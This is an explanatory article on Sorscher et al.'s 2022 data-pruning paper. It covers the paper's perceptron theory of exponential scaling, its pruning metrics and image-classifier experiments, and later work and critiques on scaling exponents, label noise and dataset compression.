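# Beating power-law scaling through data pruning: Sorscher et al. (2022)

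## Power-law scaling and the paper's claim

Data pruning means choosing a subset of a dataset once, before training a machine-learning model, and discarding the rest. It can save storage and computing time. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher et al. (2022) argued that it could also change how fast a model improves as its training set grows. A neural network's error usually falls slowly as the training set grows, following a power law. In theory, they argued, keeping only well-chosen examples can make error fall exponentially with the number kept.

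### Neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that links a network's test error (its error on examples it never trained on) to the resources spent on training. Those resources may be the number of training examples, the number of adjustable parameters in the model, or the amount of computation. When data is the bottleneck, the usual form is

error = A × P^(−ν)

where P is the number of training examples, A is a constant and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the exponent. Under power-law scaling, each equal proportional cut in error multiplies the data by the same factor.

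When the exponent ν is small, reducing error takes much more data. Cutting error from 3% to 2% divides it by 1.5, so the data must grow by a factor of 1.5^(1/ν). That factor is 1.5 at ν = 1, 10 at ν = 0.176, and about 71 at ν = 0.095. Cutting error by another third, from 2% to 1.33%, multiplies the data by the same factor again. Sorscher and colleagues use the step from 3% to 2% as an example and say it may take ten times the data, which corresponds to ν = 0.176. They also mention large image models for which adding 2 billion training images to an initial 1 billion raised accuracy by only a few percentage points.

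The exponent 0.095, which they also cite, comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text. They measured cross-entropy loss rather than classification error. This loss is the average of −log p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The 71-fold increase therefore illustrates what an exponent of 0.095 means, but does not predict how much more data an image classifier would need to get from 3% to 2% error. For language models, the exponent implies that ten times the data lowers the loss by about 20%, close to the drop from 3.4 to 2.8 nats that Sorscher and colleagues quote.

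### Newer estimates of the exponent

Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, known as the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they fitted their curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, showed that this omission can shrink the fitted exponent by more than half. They refitted the data behind Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide computation between model size and training data, and obtained a data exponent of about 0.37. Separate fits for each model size gave exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the true value is one third and hardly depends on the details of the data.

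The exponent of one third describes only the reducible loss, the part above the floor, so it may be a much smaller improvement on 0.095 than it appears. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, for a model so large that its size no longer matters, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens cuts the reducible loss by 57%. The total loss falls by only 21%, from about 2.88 to 2.27 nats, which is close to what the older formula gives. The two fits differ more on larger datasets, where the newer curve flattens towards its floor.

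Researchers also disagree about whether the exponent is one third. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The predictions were 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles and 0.185 for a collection of simple machine-written stories, and small models trained from scratch on those texts roughly matched them. Liu and Gore suggest that such low values belong to an early stage of training and that the curve steepens later. Cutting the reducible loss by a third takes about 3.4 times as much data if the exponent is one third, and about 18 times as much if it is 0.141.

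### Redundant examples

Sorscher and colleagues attributed the slow improvement under power-law scaling to redundant training data. As a random sample grows, more of the new examples resemble ones the network has already learned from, so each adds less information about where the boundary between classes lies. If redundancy is the cause, a network that skips the redundant examples should need far fewer examples.

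The best case would be exponential scaling, in which error = B × e^(−P/P₀), with B and P₀ constants. Cutting error by a given proportion then always takes the same number of additional examples. The table compares the two kinds of scaling for an imaginary classifier that reaches 3% error with 1 million examples. Its last column arbitrarily assumes that each further cut in error by a third takes another 200,000 examples.

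| Test error | Power law, ν = 0.176 | Power law, ν = 0.095 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2% | 10 million | 71 million | 1.2 million |
| 1.33% | 100 million | 5.1 billion | 1.4 million |
| 0.89% | 1 billion | 364 billion | 1.6 million |

The exponential column counts the kept set, the examples that remain after pruning and that the model trains on. Choosing them still requires a larger pool of examples.

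*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the diagnosis some support from language models. It tracked the loss on individual tokens while models of up to 6 billion parameters trained. The loss on a given token typically stayed flat, dropped quickly, and then went flat again. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, and this spread of learning times was enough to reproduce the power-law shape of the overall loss curve. Late in training, then, much of an ordinary batch consists of tokens that the model already predicts about as well as it ever will. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to text whose tokens were due to be learned next, validation loss fell 11% faster, which is useful but far short of what the last column of the table shows.

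This kind of redundancy may not fully explain power-law scaling. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small language models on random walks over a random graph, which have no power laws and no long tail of rare patterns, and the loss still followed a power law. The model's task there amounts to estimating a table of probabilities, and even simple counting reduces the loss from sampling noise only in proportion to 1/P. If a learner is mostly averaging out noise, it is not obvious that discarding examples would help.

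### Pruning metrics

A pruning metric ranks the examples in a dataset by difficulty or usefulness to determine which ones to discard. By the metric's estimate, easy examples lie far from the boundary between classes and hard examples lie close to it. By 2022 researchers had proposed several such metrics for image classifiers, and the usual practice was to keep the hard examples and drop the easy ones.

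Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted each training example's forgetting events, the times a network classified it correctly and then incorrectly the next time that example came up. This count is the example's forgetting score, and examples the network never classified correctly rank as the hardest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, networks learned about 31% of the images and never forgot them in any of five runs. These tended to be easily recognizable pictures, such as a plane against a clear sky. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of images with the fewest forgetting events, retrained from scratch and got comparable accuracy. When they removed images at random, accuracy fell quickly.

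A forgetting score takes a good part of a training run to compute. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for a score that would work after only a few passes through the data, and arrived at EL2N, short for "error L2-norm":

EL2N = average of ‖p − y‖₂

Here p is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, y is the correct answer written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for every other, and ‖ ‖₂ is the length of a vector. If there are three classes and the first is correct, a network that outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives the example a score of about 0.12, while one that outputs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 gives it about 1.07. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten separately trained networks, because a single network ranked the examples less reliably. Using these averages, they discarded half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy,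 and about a quarter of CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, with little or no loss. Accuracy dropped sharply at extreme levels of pruning, perhaps because the few remaining examples no longer covered every kind of image in the test set. They later corrected the paper for a software bug that had affected a related score computed before any training, but not the EL2N results.

The most direct measure, and the most expensive, is the memorization score, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated at scale. It is a difference between two probabilities:

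memorization = Pr(correct on the example, having trained on it) − Pr(correct on the example, having trained on everything else)

A score near 0 means the network can learn the right answer from the other data, so the example is redundant. A score near 1 means the network gets the example right only if it was trained on it. Estimating the score one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained many networks on random subsets, each with 70% of the data, and for every example compared the networks trained on it with those that were not. For ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million labeled photographs, this still took 2,000 networks. They wanted to explain memorization and did not propose using the score to shrink datasets, but it measures fairly directly how redundant each example is, which is what someone pruning a dataset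 needs to know.

All three scores have trouble with wrong labels. When Toneva and colleagues deliberately mislabeled 20% of CIFAR-10, the mislabeled images were among the most forgotten. Feldman and Zhang found that highly memorized images were a mixture of unusual examples and errors. Keeping the hardest examples therefore also keeps a dataset's mistakes. Paul and colleagues improved accuracy by leaving out a small group of examples with the highest EL2N scores. The scores also require a label for every example, which limits the savings if labeling is the main expense.

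Active learning is a related technique, but its purpose is to reduce the amount of labeling needed. It starts with mostly unlabeled data, trains a model, gets the labels that would help most, and repeats. Data pruning selects examples once, and a new model then trains from scratch on them. Both methods can use the same score to choose examples. One earlier group trained a large ensemble of networks, kept the images on which the networks were least certain, and matched full accuracy with 80% of ImageNet. According to Sorscher and colleagues, this uncertainty score was the only existing metric with a good record at that scale.

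### The paper and its publication

Ben Sorscher and Surya Ganguli worked in the applied physics department at Stanford University, and Ganguli, who had also helped to devise EL2N, held a second post at Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company. Robert Geirhos was at the University of Tübingen, and Shashank Shekhar and Ari Morcos were at Meta AI. They list four contributions:

1. A mathematical theory of pruning for a simple classifier. It predicts exponential scaling if the learner prunes a larger share as the pool grows, and it predicts that keeping easy examples works better when data is scarce.
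2. Experiments that look for the same effects in real image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers).
3. A comparison of ten pruning metrics on ImageNet, the first at that scale, in which most did poorly.
4. A new, cheaper metric that needs no labels.

The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences, where it and the Chinchilla study were among the 13 outstanding papers in the main track. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022), the organizers noted that recent work on scaling laws had treated data quality as uniform, and credited the paper with renewing attention to selecting good data.

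The central claim became weaker between the first version and the published one. In the abstract of June 2022, Sorscher and colleagues claimed exponential scaling "in theory and practice". In the published abstract of *Beyond neural scaling laws*, exponential scaling is a theoretical possibility ("potentially even"), and the experiments show "better than power law scaling in practice". Better than power law scaling is much easier to achieve than exponential scaling, because an error curve can drop faster than a power law over the range an experiment covers without being exponential, and it may follow a power law again beyond that range.

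The revision did not remove every claim of exponential scaling. The introduction to the published paper still describes it as possible "both in theory and practice", and the list of contributions refers to "signatures of exponential scaling" in the experiments. Readers who know the paper from its introduction or first version may well remember a stronger result than the one in the final abstract. Ganguli also co-authored the 2026 study of language statistics, in which Cagnetta and colleagues credit the 2022 paper only with "better than power-law scaling".

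## The theory: how choosing examples changes the error curve

The prediction of exponential scaling comes from a calculation for the perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the input goes in one class, and if negative, in the other. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Image classifiers have far more complicated boundaries, but a perceptron's error after pruning can be calculated almost exactly.

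### The teacher, the probe and the student

Each example x is a list of N independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The teacher is a perceptron with weights T, and it supplies the correct label:

y = sign(T · x)

These labels contain no mistakes. N and the size of the pool are both very large, so what matters is the number of examples per parameter. Below, α stands for the number of kept examples per parameter. The procedure has four steps:

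1. Train a probe briefly on the pool.
2. Measure how far each example lies from the probe's boundary. This distance is the example's margin.
3. Keep the fraction f of the pool with the smallest margins, which are the hardest examples.
4. Train a new perceptron, the student, from scratch on the kept set.

The probe enters the calculation only through θ, the angle between its weights and the teacher's. Sorscher and colleagues replaced the trained probe with a random vector at that angle, which leaves out any link between a real probe's mistakes and the particular pool it trained on. The student is a maximum-margin classifier: of all the weights that classify the kept set correctly, it has those that leave the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest example. Its test error is

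error = arccos(R) / π

where R is the student's overlap with the teacher, the cosine of the angle between their weights. An angle of 9°, for example, gives an error of 5%.

Suppose the probe matches the teacher exactly, N is 200 and the pool has 20,000 examples. Distances from the teacher's boundary follow a normal distribution, so 10% of the examples lie within 0.126 standard deviations of the boundary. Keeping the hardest 10% leaves these 2,000 examples, and α is 2,000/200 = 10.

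Sorscher and colleagues found R using the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials. They used it to calculate the volume of student weights consistent with the kept set. The calculation requires the average of the logarithm of this volume over random datasets, which is hard to compute directly. The replica method instead averages the nth power of the volume, which is equivalent to studying n copies of the student that share one dataset, and then lets n go to zero. As the required margin widens, the volume shrinks until only the maximum-margin student is left. The calculation gives a short set of equations to solve numerically. The replica method is not rigorous, but the predicted errors closely matched simulations with N = 200.

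### Easy or hard examples

In this model, keeping the hardest examples, the usual practice before 2022, helps only if the pool is large. With a small pool, keeping the hardest examples gives a higher error than a random sample of the same size, and keeping the easiest works better.

If we flip the sign of every input whose label is negative, all the examples lie on the same side of the teacher's boundary. The average component along the teacher's direction is then 0.80 for random examples, 2.06 for the easiest 10% and 0.06 for the hardest 10%. The other N − 1 directions contain only noise, so a student with few hard examples per parameter mostly fits noise. Once there are enough examples to determine the teacher's direction roughly, those near the boundary are more useful because they reveal small errors in where the student places it.

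In an appendix, Sorscher and colleagues considered keeping a band of examples at any chosen distance from the boundary. The best band starts among the easiest examples and moves toward the boundary as the kept set grows, passing through examples of intermediate difficulty. They suggest that earlier researchers missed this shift from easy to hard examples because those researchers started from large datasets. They also found a similar shift in an image classifier.

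### Fixed and shrinking fractions

With a random sample, the perceptron's error is proportional to 1/α, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. This is a power law with exponent 1, much steeper than the curves for large neural networks.

If the learner always keeps the same fraction of the hardest examples, the error at first drops exponentially as the pool grows, but then becomes proportional to 1/α again. This happens because a maximum-margin student depends only on the examples nearest its boundary, and these lie in a thinner layer as the pool grows. Eventually the layer is much thinner than the band of kept examples, so the discarded examples would have made no difference to the student. Keeping 10% then gives the same error as training on the whole pool. This is a useful reduction, but it stays at a factor of ten however large the pool gets, and halving the error still requires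 doubling the kept set.

To do better, the learner has to keep a smaller fraction of the examples as the pool grows, so that the band narrows along with the layer. Each size of kept set has a best combination of pool size and fraction kept, and the errors at these combinations form the best-achievable curve. Sorscher and colleagues found that with a perfect probe, this curve falls at least exponentially with α, although the pool has to grow much faster than the kept set.

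### Information per example

The difference between the two curves comes down to how much each new example narrows the range of possible students. Let S be the logarithm of the volume of weights consistent with the data, divided by N. The students still in contention lie within an angle of the teacher that is roughly proportional to the error, so

S ≈ ln(error) + constant

The information gain per example, I, is the rate at which S falls as α rises. For random examples, I is proportional to 1/α. A label is informative only if the remaining candidates disagree about it, and they disagree about fewer random inputs as they get closer to the teacher. If I = 1/α, S falls as −ln α and the error is proportional to 1/α. If I stays constant at 1 nat, S falls as −α and the error is proportional to e^(−α).

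Sorscher et al. calculated that under the best pruning, the information gained per example, I, levels off at 1 nat instead of falling to zero. At that rate, a model with 200 parameters would halve its error with about every 139 additional examples kept, however low the error already was.

Query by committee, a method from the early 1990s, also gives a steady gain. The learner takes several students that agree with all the labels so far and requests the label of an input on which they disagree. Each label rules out a sizable share of the remaining candidate students, so the error falls exponentially. The learner needs no advance knowledge of the teacher, but it has to request labels as it goes.

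Sorscher and colleagues found that their best pruning beats even this exponential, which they attribute to information about the teacher from the probe. The figure of 1 nat fits that explanation. A learner that judges the odds of each answer correctly gains at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on average from a yes-or-no label, so the rest must come from how the examples were chosen.

### Imperfect probes

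A real probe is at some angle θ to the teacher, and it ranks examples by distance from its own boundary. Examples on the probe's boundary lie at a typical distance of sin θ from the teacher's, which is 0.17 standard deviations at 10° and 0.34 at 20°. Pruning harder brings the kept examples closer to the probe's boundary but not to the teacher's, so beyond some point it stops helping.

Sorscher and colleagues estimated this minimum useful fraction by calculating what fraction of the pool a perfect probe would keep if its examples were at the same typical distance. For large kept sets, the fraction is 24% at 10° and 46% at 20°. The table adds two smaller angles, calculated with the same formula. Its last column, the reciprocal of the minimum fraction, is roughly how many times smaller the kept set can be than a random sample that gives the same error.

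| Angle between probe and teacher | Probe's own error | Minimum useful fraction | Lasting saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.6% | 2.4% | about 41-fold |
| 5° | 2.8% | 12% | about 8-fold |
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% | about 4-fold |
| 20° | 11.1% | 46% | about 2-fold |

With any imperfect probe, the best achievable error curve falls exponentially only for a while, then returns to a power law with the same exponent as before. A better probe delays this return and leaves a larger saving. The savings are approximate because the minimum fractions, unlike the error curves, come from a heuristic argument.

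### Where the ranking comes from

The perfect-probe result is circular if treated as a practical method, because a probe at θ = 0 already classifies every input correctly and leaves no reason to train a student. This is plainer in another appendix calculation, where the pool is infinite and examples are kept at the best distance from the boundary. The student then recovers the teacher exactly from a kept set of any size. This shows how much of the teacher's rule the student can learn from a well-informed selection, though Sorscher and colleagues dismiss the result as "of no practical consequence" because it needs an infinite pool.

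Choosing examples with an imperfect probe is not circular, because the labels come from the teacher and can correct the probe's mistakes. A probe trained thoroughly on the whole pool would rank the examples accurately, but it would already have learned most of what it could from the pool. Pruning would then mainly help other models that train on the kept set later.

One possible solution is to use the student as the next probe, rank the pool again and repeat. The minimum useful fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to θ, so each improvement in the probe allows harder pruning in the next round. If the savings in the table hold in each round, keeping the same, sufficiently large number of examples each time should cut the angle by about the same factor. The error would then fall exponentially with the total number of examples used. This is only a rough argument, and it assumes correct labels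 and a fresh supply of examples near the boundary. Query by committee makes it plausible, since the learner's partial knowledge is enough to guide selection there too. However, repeated ranking and retraining is closer to active learning than to data pruning, and it requires several rounds of training.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Every result so far assumes that the labels are correct. Without that assumption, active learning can lose its exponential scaling. In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen proved a lower bound for cases where even the best available classifier disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. In the worst case, coming within ε of that classifier's error takes a number of labels proportional to (η/ε)². Halving ε then takes four times as many labels, which is a power law. The bound is small while ε is larger than η, so error can still fall exponentially at first.

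The location of label noise matters as much as its amount. If every label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, a learner can correct for the mistakes by taking a majority vote over a few more examples from the same region. Noise does much more harm if labels near the boundary are close to coin tosses, as they might be for blurred or ambiguous photographs. A learner that keeps hard examples gets its data from that region, and telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time takes around 10,000 tosses. The bound does not cover a pruner that can recognize wrong labels or has outside knowledge of the teacher.

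Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extended the perceptron theory to cover wrong labels. In their model, one rule labels the training data, another gives the true labels at test time, and a third ranks the examples. The angles between the three determine how good the labels and the ranking are. The student fits the labels by least squares, so Dohmatob and colleagues could prove an exact formula for the error with random matrix theory instead of the replica method. Across 15 simulated settings, the formula was off by 1.8% on average.

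One of their theorems assumes plentiful data, a nearly perfect ranking and a fixed fraction to keep. Keeping the hardest examples then gives the lowest error if the training labels are also nearly perfect, while keeping the easiest does if the labels come from a poor rule. In Sorscher et al., the best choice depended on the size of the pool, but here keeping easy examples is better when the labels are bad, even if data is abundant. This makes sense geometrically, because a labeling rule at a slight angle to the true one makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary.

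The theorem compares ways of choosing the same number of examples, so it does not settle whether to prune at all. Dohmatob and colleagues tested that by simulating small and large pools with good and poor labels, keeping either hard or random examples. Pruning gave the lowest error only when the pool was large and the labels were accurate. In the other three cases, keeping every example was best. The settings they report for accurate labels are inconsistent, though. The ranking rule has an overlap of 1 with the truth but 0.5 with the labeling rule, even though the truth and the labeling rule are the same vector in that case. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact curves. The least-squares student may also bias the results toward pruning, because examples far from the boundary influence it but hardly affect a maximum-margin student.

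Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain a puzzle about language models. LIMO and s1, both from 2025, are projects that fine-tuned a model on a small, carefully selected set of difficult problems with worked solutions. The test was the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. According to the scores that Dohmatob and colleagues collected, the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got 16.5% on the 2024 exam. Training on s1's full pool of 59,000 problems raised this to 53.3%, and training on 1,000 problems selected from that pool raised it to 56.7%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, more data generally helped:

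| Training problems | Score on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | 52.1% |
| 114,000 | 47.9% |
| 1 million | 64.9% |

Their explanation is that the base model acts as a good labeling rule for typical questions and a poor one for the hardest, so a small set of hard examples is enough only for typical questions. The scores are weak evidence for the theory. The 2024 exam has 30 questions, so the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is a single question. The scores on the hardest questions come from training sets that differ in source as well as size. The comparison with the theory is also loose. Dohmatob and colleagues note elsewhere that a stronger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, writes the worked solutions in these projects, so the quality of the solutions depends on that model and not on the base model. The scores do show that 1,000 selected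 problems can do about as well as 59,000 on an average question, at least for a model that has already learned a lot of mathematics.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested repeated retraining on ImageNet, with a model that learned from its own guesses at the labels. Accuracy declined over the rounds when the model trained on every image, and held steady when it kept only hard images whose labels passed a check. This falls short of the steady improvement that retraining the probe would need to produce. They leave the theory of repeated ranking and retraining to future work, so it remains unclear how well retraining the probe works when labels are wrong.

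### Compression without a teacher

*A Universal Compression Theory for Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Neural Scaling Laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shrink a dataset without ranking examples by difficulty. The method relies on the training loss being an average over examples, so their order does not matter. It finds a cluster of very similar examples and changes their weights in the average so that some drop to zero, while the cluster's mean, spread and a number of higher-order averages stay the same. Repeating this leaves a small set of weighted examples, and a model trained on them should behave almost as if it had trained on the full dataset.

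For smooth enough models, Wang and colleagues proved that d examples can shrink to a number proportional to (log d)^m, where m is the number of dimensions needed to describe each example. No method that works for every dataset can do better, apart from a constant factor. If the loss on the full dataset follows a power law, the loss above its floor then falls with the number of retained examples d′ as

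exp(−c × d′^(1/m))

where c is a constant. With m = 1 this is exponential scaling. In higher dimensions it is much slower. Taking the formula at face value, cutting the reducible loss from 1% to 0.1% multiplies d′ by 1.5^m. That is a factor of 2.25 in two dimensions, about 58 in ten, and about 4 × 10¹⁷ in a hundred.

The computation also becomes harder as the dimension grows. Matching averages up to fifth order means tracking 21 quantities in two dimensions, 3,003 in ten and nearly 97 million in a hundred, and the method can remove examples from a cluster only if it contains more examples than there are quantities to track. Wang and colleagues tested the method on problems with two input variables. In one test, a small network trained on 1,000 weighted examples did nearly as well as one trained on the original 10,000. In another, shrinking each dataset to about 16 times the square root of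 its original size doubled the exponent of the power law. They cite estimates that language data has an effective dimension of around 10, which would make the method more practical for text, but they describe the present algorithm as too slow and memory-intensive in high dimensions.

This proof doesn't need a probe, so it avoids the circularity. It supports the idea that large datasets are redundant, since it needs no information about which examples are hard. But a model trained on the compressed set only learns what it would have learned from the full dataset, including any mistakes. The smoothness condition is also restrictive, because it has to hold for the whole training process, from dataset to finished model, and Wang and colleagues say it is not clear in theory that it does.

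## The experiments: image classifiers and larger datasets

Sorscher and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from trained networks, because photographs have no known teacher whose boundary could show which examples are hard. They used ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, with 18 layers for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 50 layers for ImageNet.

### The scaling tests

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the ranking came from ten probes. Each probe trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 40 on SVHN (an epoch is one pass through the data), and Sorscher and colleagues averaged the resulting EL2N scores. They then trained a new network from scratch for 200 epochs on the hardest images. On ImageNet they used memorization scores instead, and trained 97 models to cover different pool sizes and fractions kept. They tested three predictions from the theory:

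1. Keeping the hardest examples should help if the pool is large and hurt if it is small. This held, and on CIFAR-10 keeping the easiest images worked better when the pool was small.
2. If the fraction kept stays fixed as the pool grows, error should follow a power law with the same exponent as for random samples. Sorscher and colleagues report that this held on all three datasets.
3. If the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows, the best-achievable curve should fall faster than a power law. It did on all three datasets, at the larger pool sizes and with harder pruning.

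Dohmatob and colleagues later found the switch from easy to hard examples on ImageNet too. Keeping easy images worked better with 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better with 1.2 million. But in their experiment, a network trained on the initial images also supplied the labels, so the larger pool had better labels, and either its size or its labels could explain the switch.

The theory also predicts that a poor ranking limits how far pruning can help. To test this, Sorscher and colleagues ranked SVHN twice, once with probes trained for 4 epochs and once with probes trained for 40. The best-achievable curve stayed above a power law with the 4-epoch ranking, as expected if there is a minimum useful fraction, but fell below it with the 40-epoch ranking. Only the quality of the ranking changed, so this is good evidence for the theory's account of imperfect probes.

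### Exponential or only steeper

SVHN provides the best evidence for exponential scaling. Sorscher and colleagues trained another 300 models near its best-achievable curve and fitted both a power law and an exponential to the results. The exponential fitted much better, so they concluded that error falls at least exponentially. But a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so many curves that bend downward there will look more like an exponential. They did not try fitting the SVHN results with a curve that drops exponentially and then returns to a power law, the shape their theory predicts for an imperfect probe.

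The SVHN scaling curves also depend on an estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited data. Sorscher and colleagues put this floor at 1.1% and subtracted it from every curve. A small mistake in the floor can make a power law appear to steepen. Suppose the true floor is 1.0%, and the error above it halves each time the data doubles:

| Data | Total error | Above the true floor (1.0%) | After subtracting 1.1% |
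|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 2× | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 4× | 1.25% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| 8× | 1.125% | 0.125% | 0.025% |

The last column falls faster with each doubling, although the underlying curve is an ordinary power law. The curve for unpruned data is a partial check, since a badly wrong floor would bend it too. But pruned models have lower error at the same size, so they are closer to the floor and a mistake in its value affects them more.

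The range of sizes is also narrow. On CIFAR-10, keeping between 20% and 100% of the pool varies the size of the kept set only fivefold. When the whole pool is kept, nothing is pruned, so the best-achievable curve has to rejoin the unpruned one. Sorscher and colleagues expected larger pools to extend the fast drop, but they could not show this with these datasets.

On ImageNet, EL2N and a new label-free metric also gave curves that fell faster than a power law, but the effect was weaker than with memorization scores. The experiments support better than power-law scaling over the dataset sizes tested, but they are too limited to establish that the curve is exponential or that it would keep falling so fast on larger datasets.

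### Ten metrics on ImageNet

Researchers had developed most pruning metrics on small datasets, so Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing metrics and two new ones on ImageNet. For each metric they kept the hardest 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the images, trained a ResNet-50, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

Most metrics still beat random pruning, but only a few matched full accuracy with 80% of the data. Researchers had already achieved this with ensemble uncertainty before 2022. On CIFAR-10, by comparison, EL2N had allowed them to discard half the images without losing accuracy. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that ImageNet is harder to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative pictures. The metrics also differed in how they ranked images by difficulty. EL2N, memorization and a count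 of how many of ten varied models misclassified an image produced fairly similar rankings, with correlations above 0.7, but many other pairs of metrics did not.

Pruning with any of the metrics made the classes less balanced. Some classes consist almost entirely of easy images, so pruning by difficulty removes most of their images. Sorscher and colleagues dealt with this by guaranteeing each class at least half the images it would have kept if every class had shrunk by the same percentage. For example, if 20% of the dataset is pruned, a class of 1,200 images would keep 960 under equal shrinking, so it is guaranteed at least 480. This rule improved accuracy. A network trained this way had accuracy on individual classes close to that of a network trained on the full dataset, apart from a very small drop on the classes that were hardest to begin with.

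### Ranking images without labels

The new label-free metric measures how unusual an image is. It has three steps:

1. Pass every image through SwAV, a network that learned from ImageNet pictures without their labels. This turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest of k centers and then moves each center to the average of its images.
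3. Measure the distance from each image to its nearest center, or prototype. Discard the images with the smallest distances, which are the most typical.

This metric matched or beat memorization, the best existing metric, as long as at least 70% to 80% of the data was kept. The images it ranked easiest were near-duplicates of one another, and those it ranked hardest were unusual. A variant that uses labels, with one prototype per class, did about as well as memorization.

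The number of clusters matters less than one might expect. Sorscher and colleagues tried 13 values of k while discarding 20% of ImageNet, including these:

| Clusters (k) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy | 88.35% | 88.76% | 89.48% | 90.27% | 90.56% | 90.57% | 88.67% |

They concluded that k makes little difference within a factor of ten of the true number of classes, 1,000. That seems slightly overstated at the lower end, because the result for k = 100 is more than a point below the result for k = 1,000, and repeated training of the same model varied by about 0.54 points either way. The differences are small for k from 200 to 10,000. Averaging the scores from five SwAV-type models did not help.

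The method still needs labels for its class-balancing rule. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledged that large unlabeled datasets would need a different rule, perhaps one that balances clusters.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Many models first learn from a large general dataset (pre-training) and then from a smaller one for a particular task (fine-tuning). Sorscher and colleagues pruned the data for each stage in separate experiments. In the first, they took a vision transformer (another type of image classifier) pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on these 5,000 images worked at least as well as fine-tuning on all 50,000. In the second, they pre-trained ResNet-50s on pruned versions of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on all of CIFAR-10. Pre-training on half of ImageNet matched the accuracy of pre-training on all of it.

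Both savings are much larger than the 20% on ImageNet, perhaps because CIFAR-10 is an easier test. It has only ten classes, and a network pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned most of the features needed to distinguish them. Fine-tuning on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images could also make up for gaps in pre-training.

### The cost of ranking

A smaller kept set saves computation only if ranking the pool costs less than pruning saves. With the settings in the 2022 paper, the costs were roughly as follows:

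| Metric and dataset | Work needed to rank the pool |
|---|---|
| EL2N, CIFAR-10 | 10 probes × 20 epochs = 200 epochs, equal to one full training run |
| EL2N, SVHN | 10 probes × 40 epochs = 400 epochs, equal to two full training runs |
| Memorization, ImageNet | 2,000 trained networks |
| Prototypes, ImageNet | One pass through an existing network, plus clustering |

Someone training a single model on CIFAR-10 would therefore do better to use all the data. If ranking the examples takes as much compute as one full training run and each later run saves 20%, the savings make up for the ranking after five later runs. Computing the memorization scores behind the best ImageNet curve required training about twenty times as many networks as the scaling test itself. The prototype metric avoids most of this computation if someone has already trained a suitable network.

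Training longer on the pruned data reduces the savings a little further. After discarding 20% of ImageNet, training for the usual number of epochs took 80% of the usual steps and gave 90.20% top-5 accuracy. Training for 92% of the usual steps raised accuracy to 90.56%, and training beyond that did not help. The gain is within the variation between runs, though all five longer settings beat the shortest one. It is also unclear how much computation pruning saved in the main ImageNet scaling test. In one appendix, Sorscher and colleagues write that every model trained for the same number of steps, which would mean pruning saved data but no training time. In another, they write that the ImageNet experiments kept the number of epochs fixed.

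Sorscher et al. proposed "foundation datasets", heavily pruned collections that many developers could reuse, so that the savings over many training runs would outweigh the effort of ranking the data once. They had in mind the collections used to train large models, such as the 400 million captioned images for OpenAI's CLIP and the 780 billion tokens for Google's PaLM.

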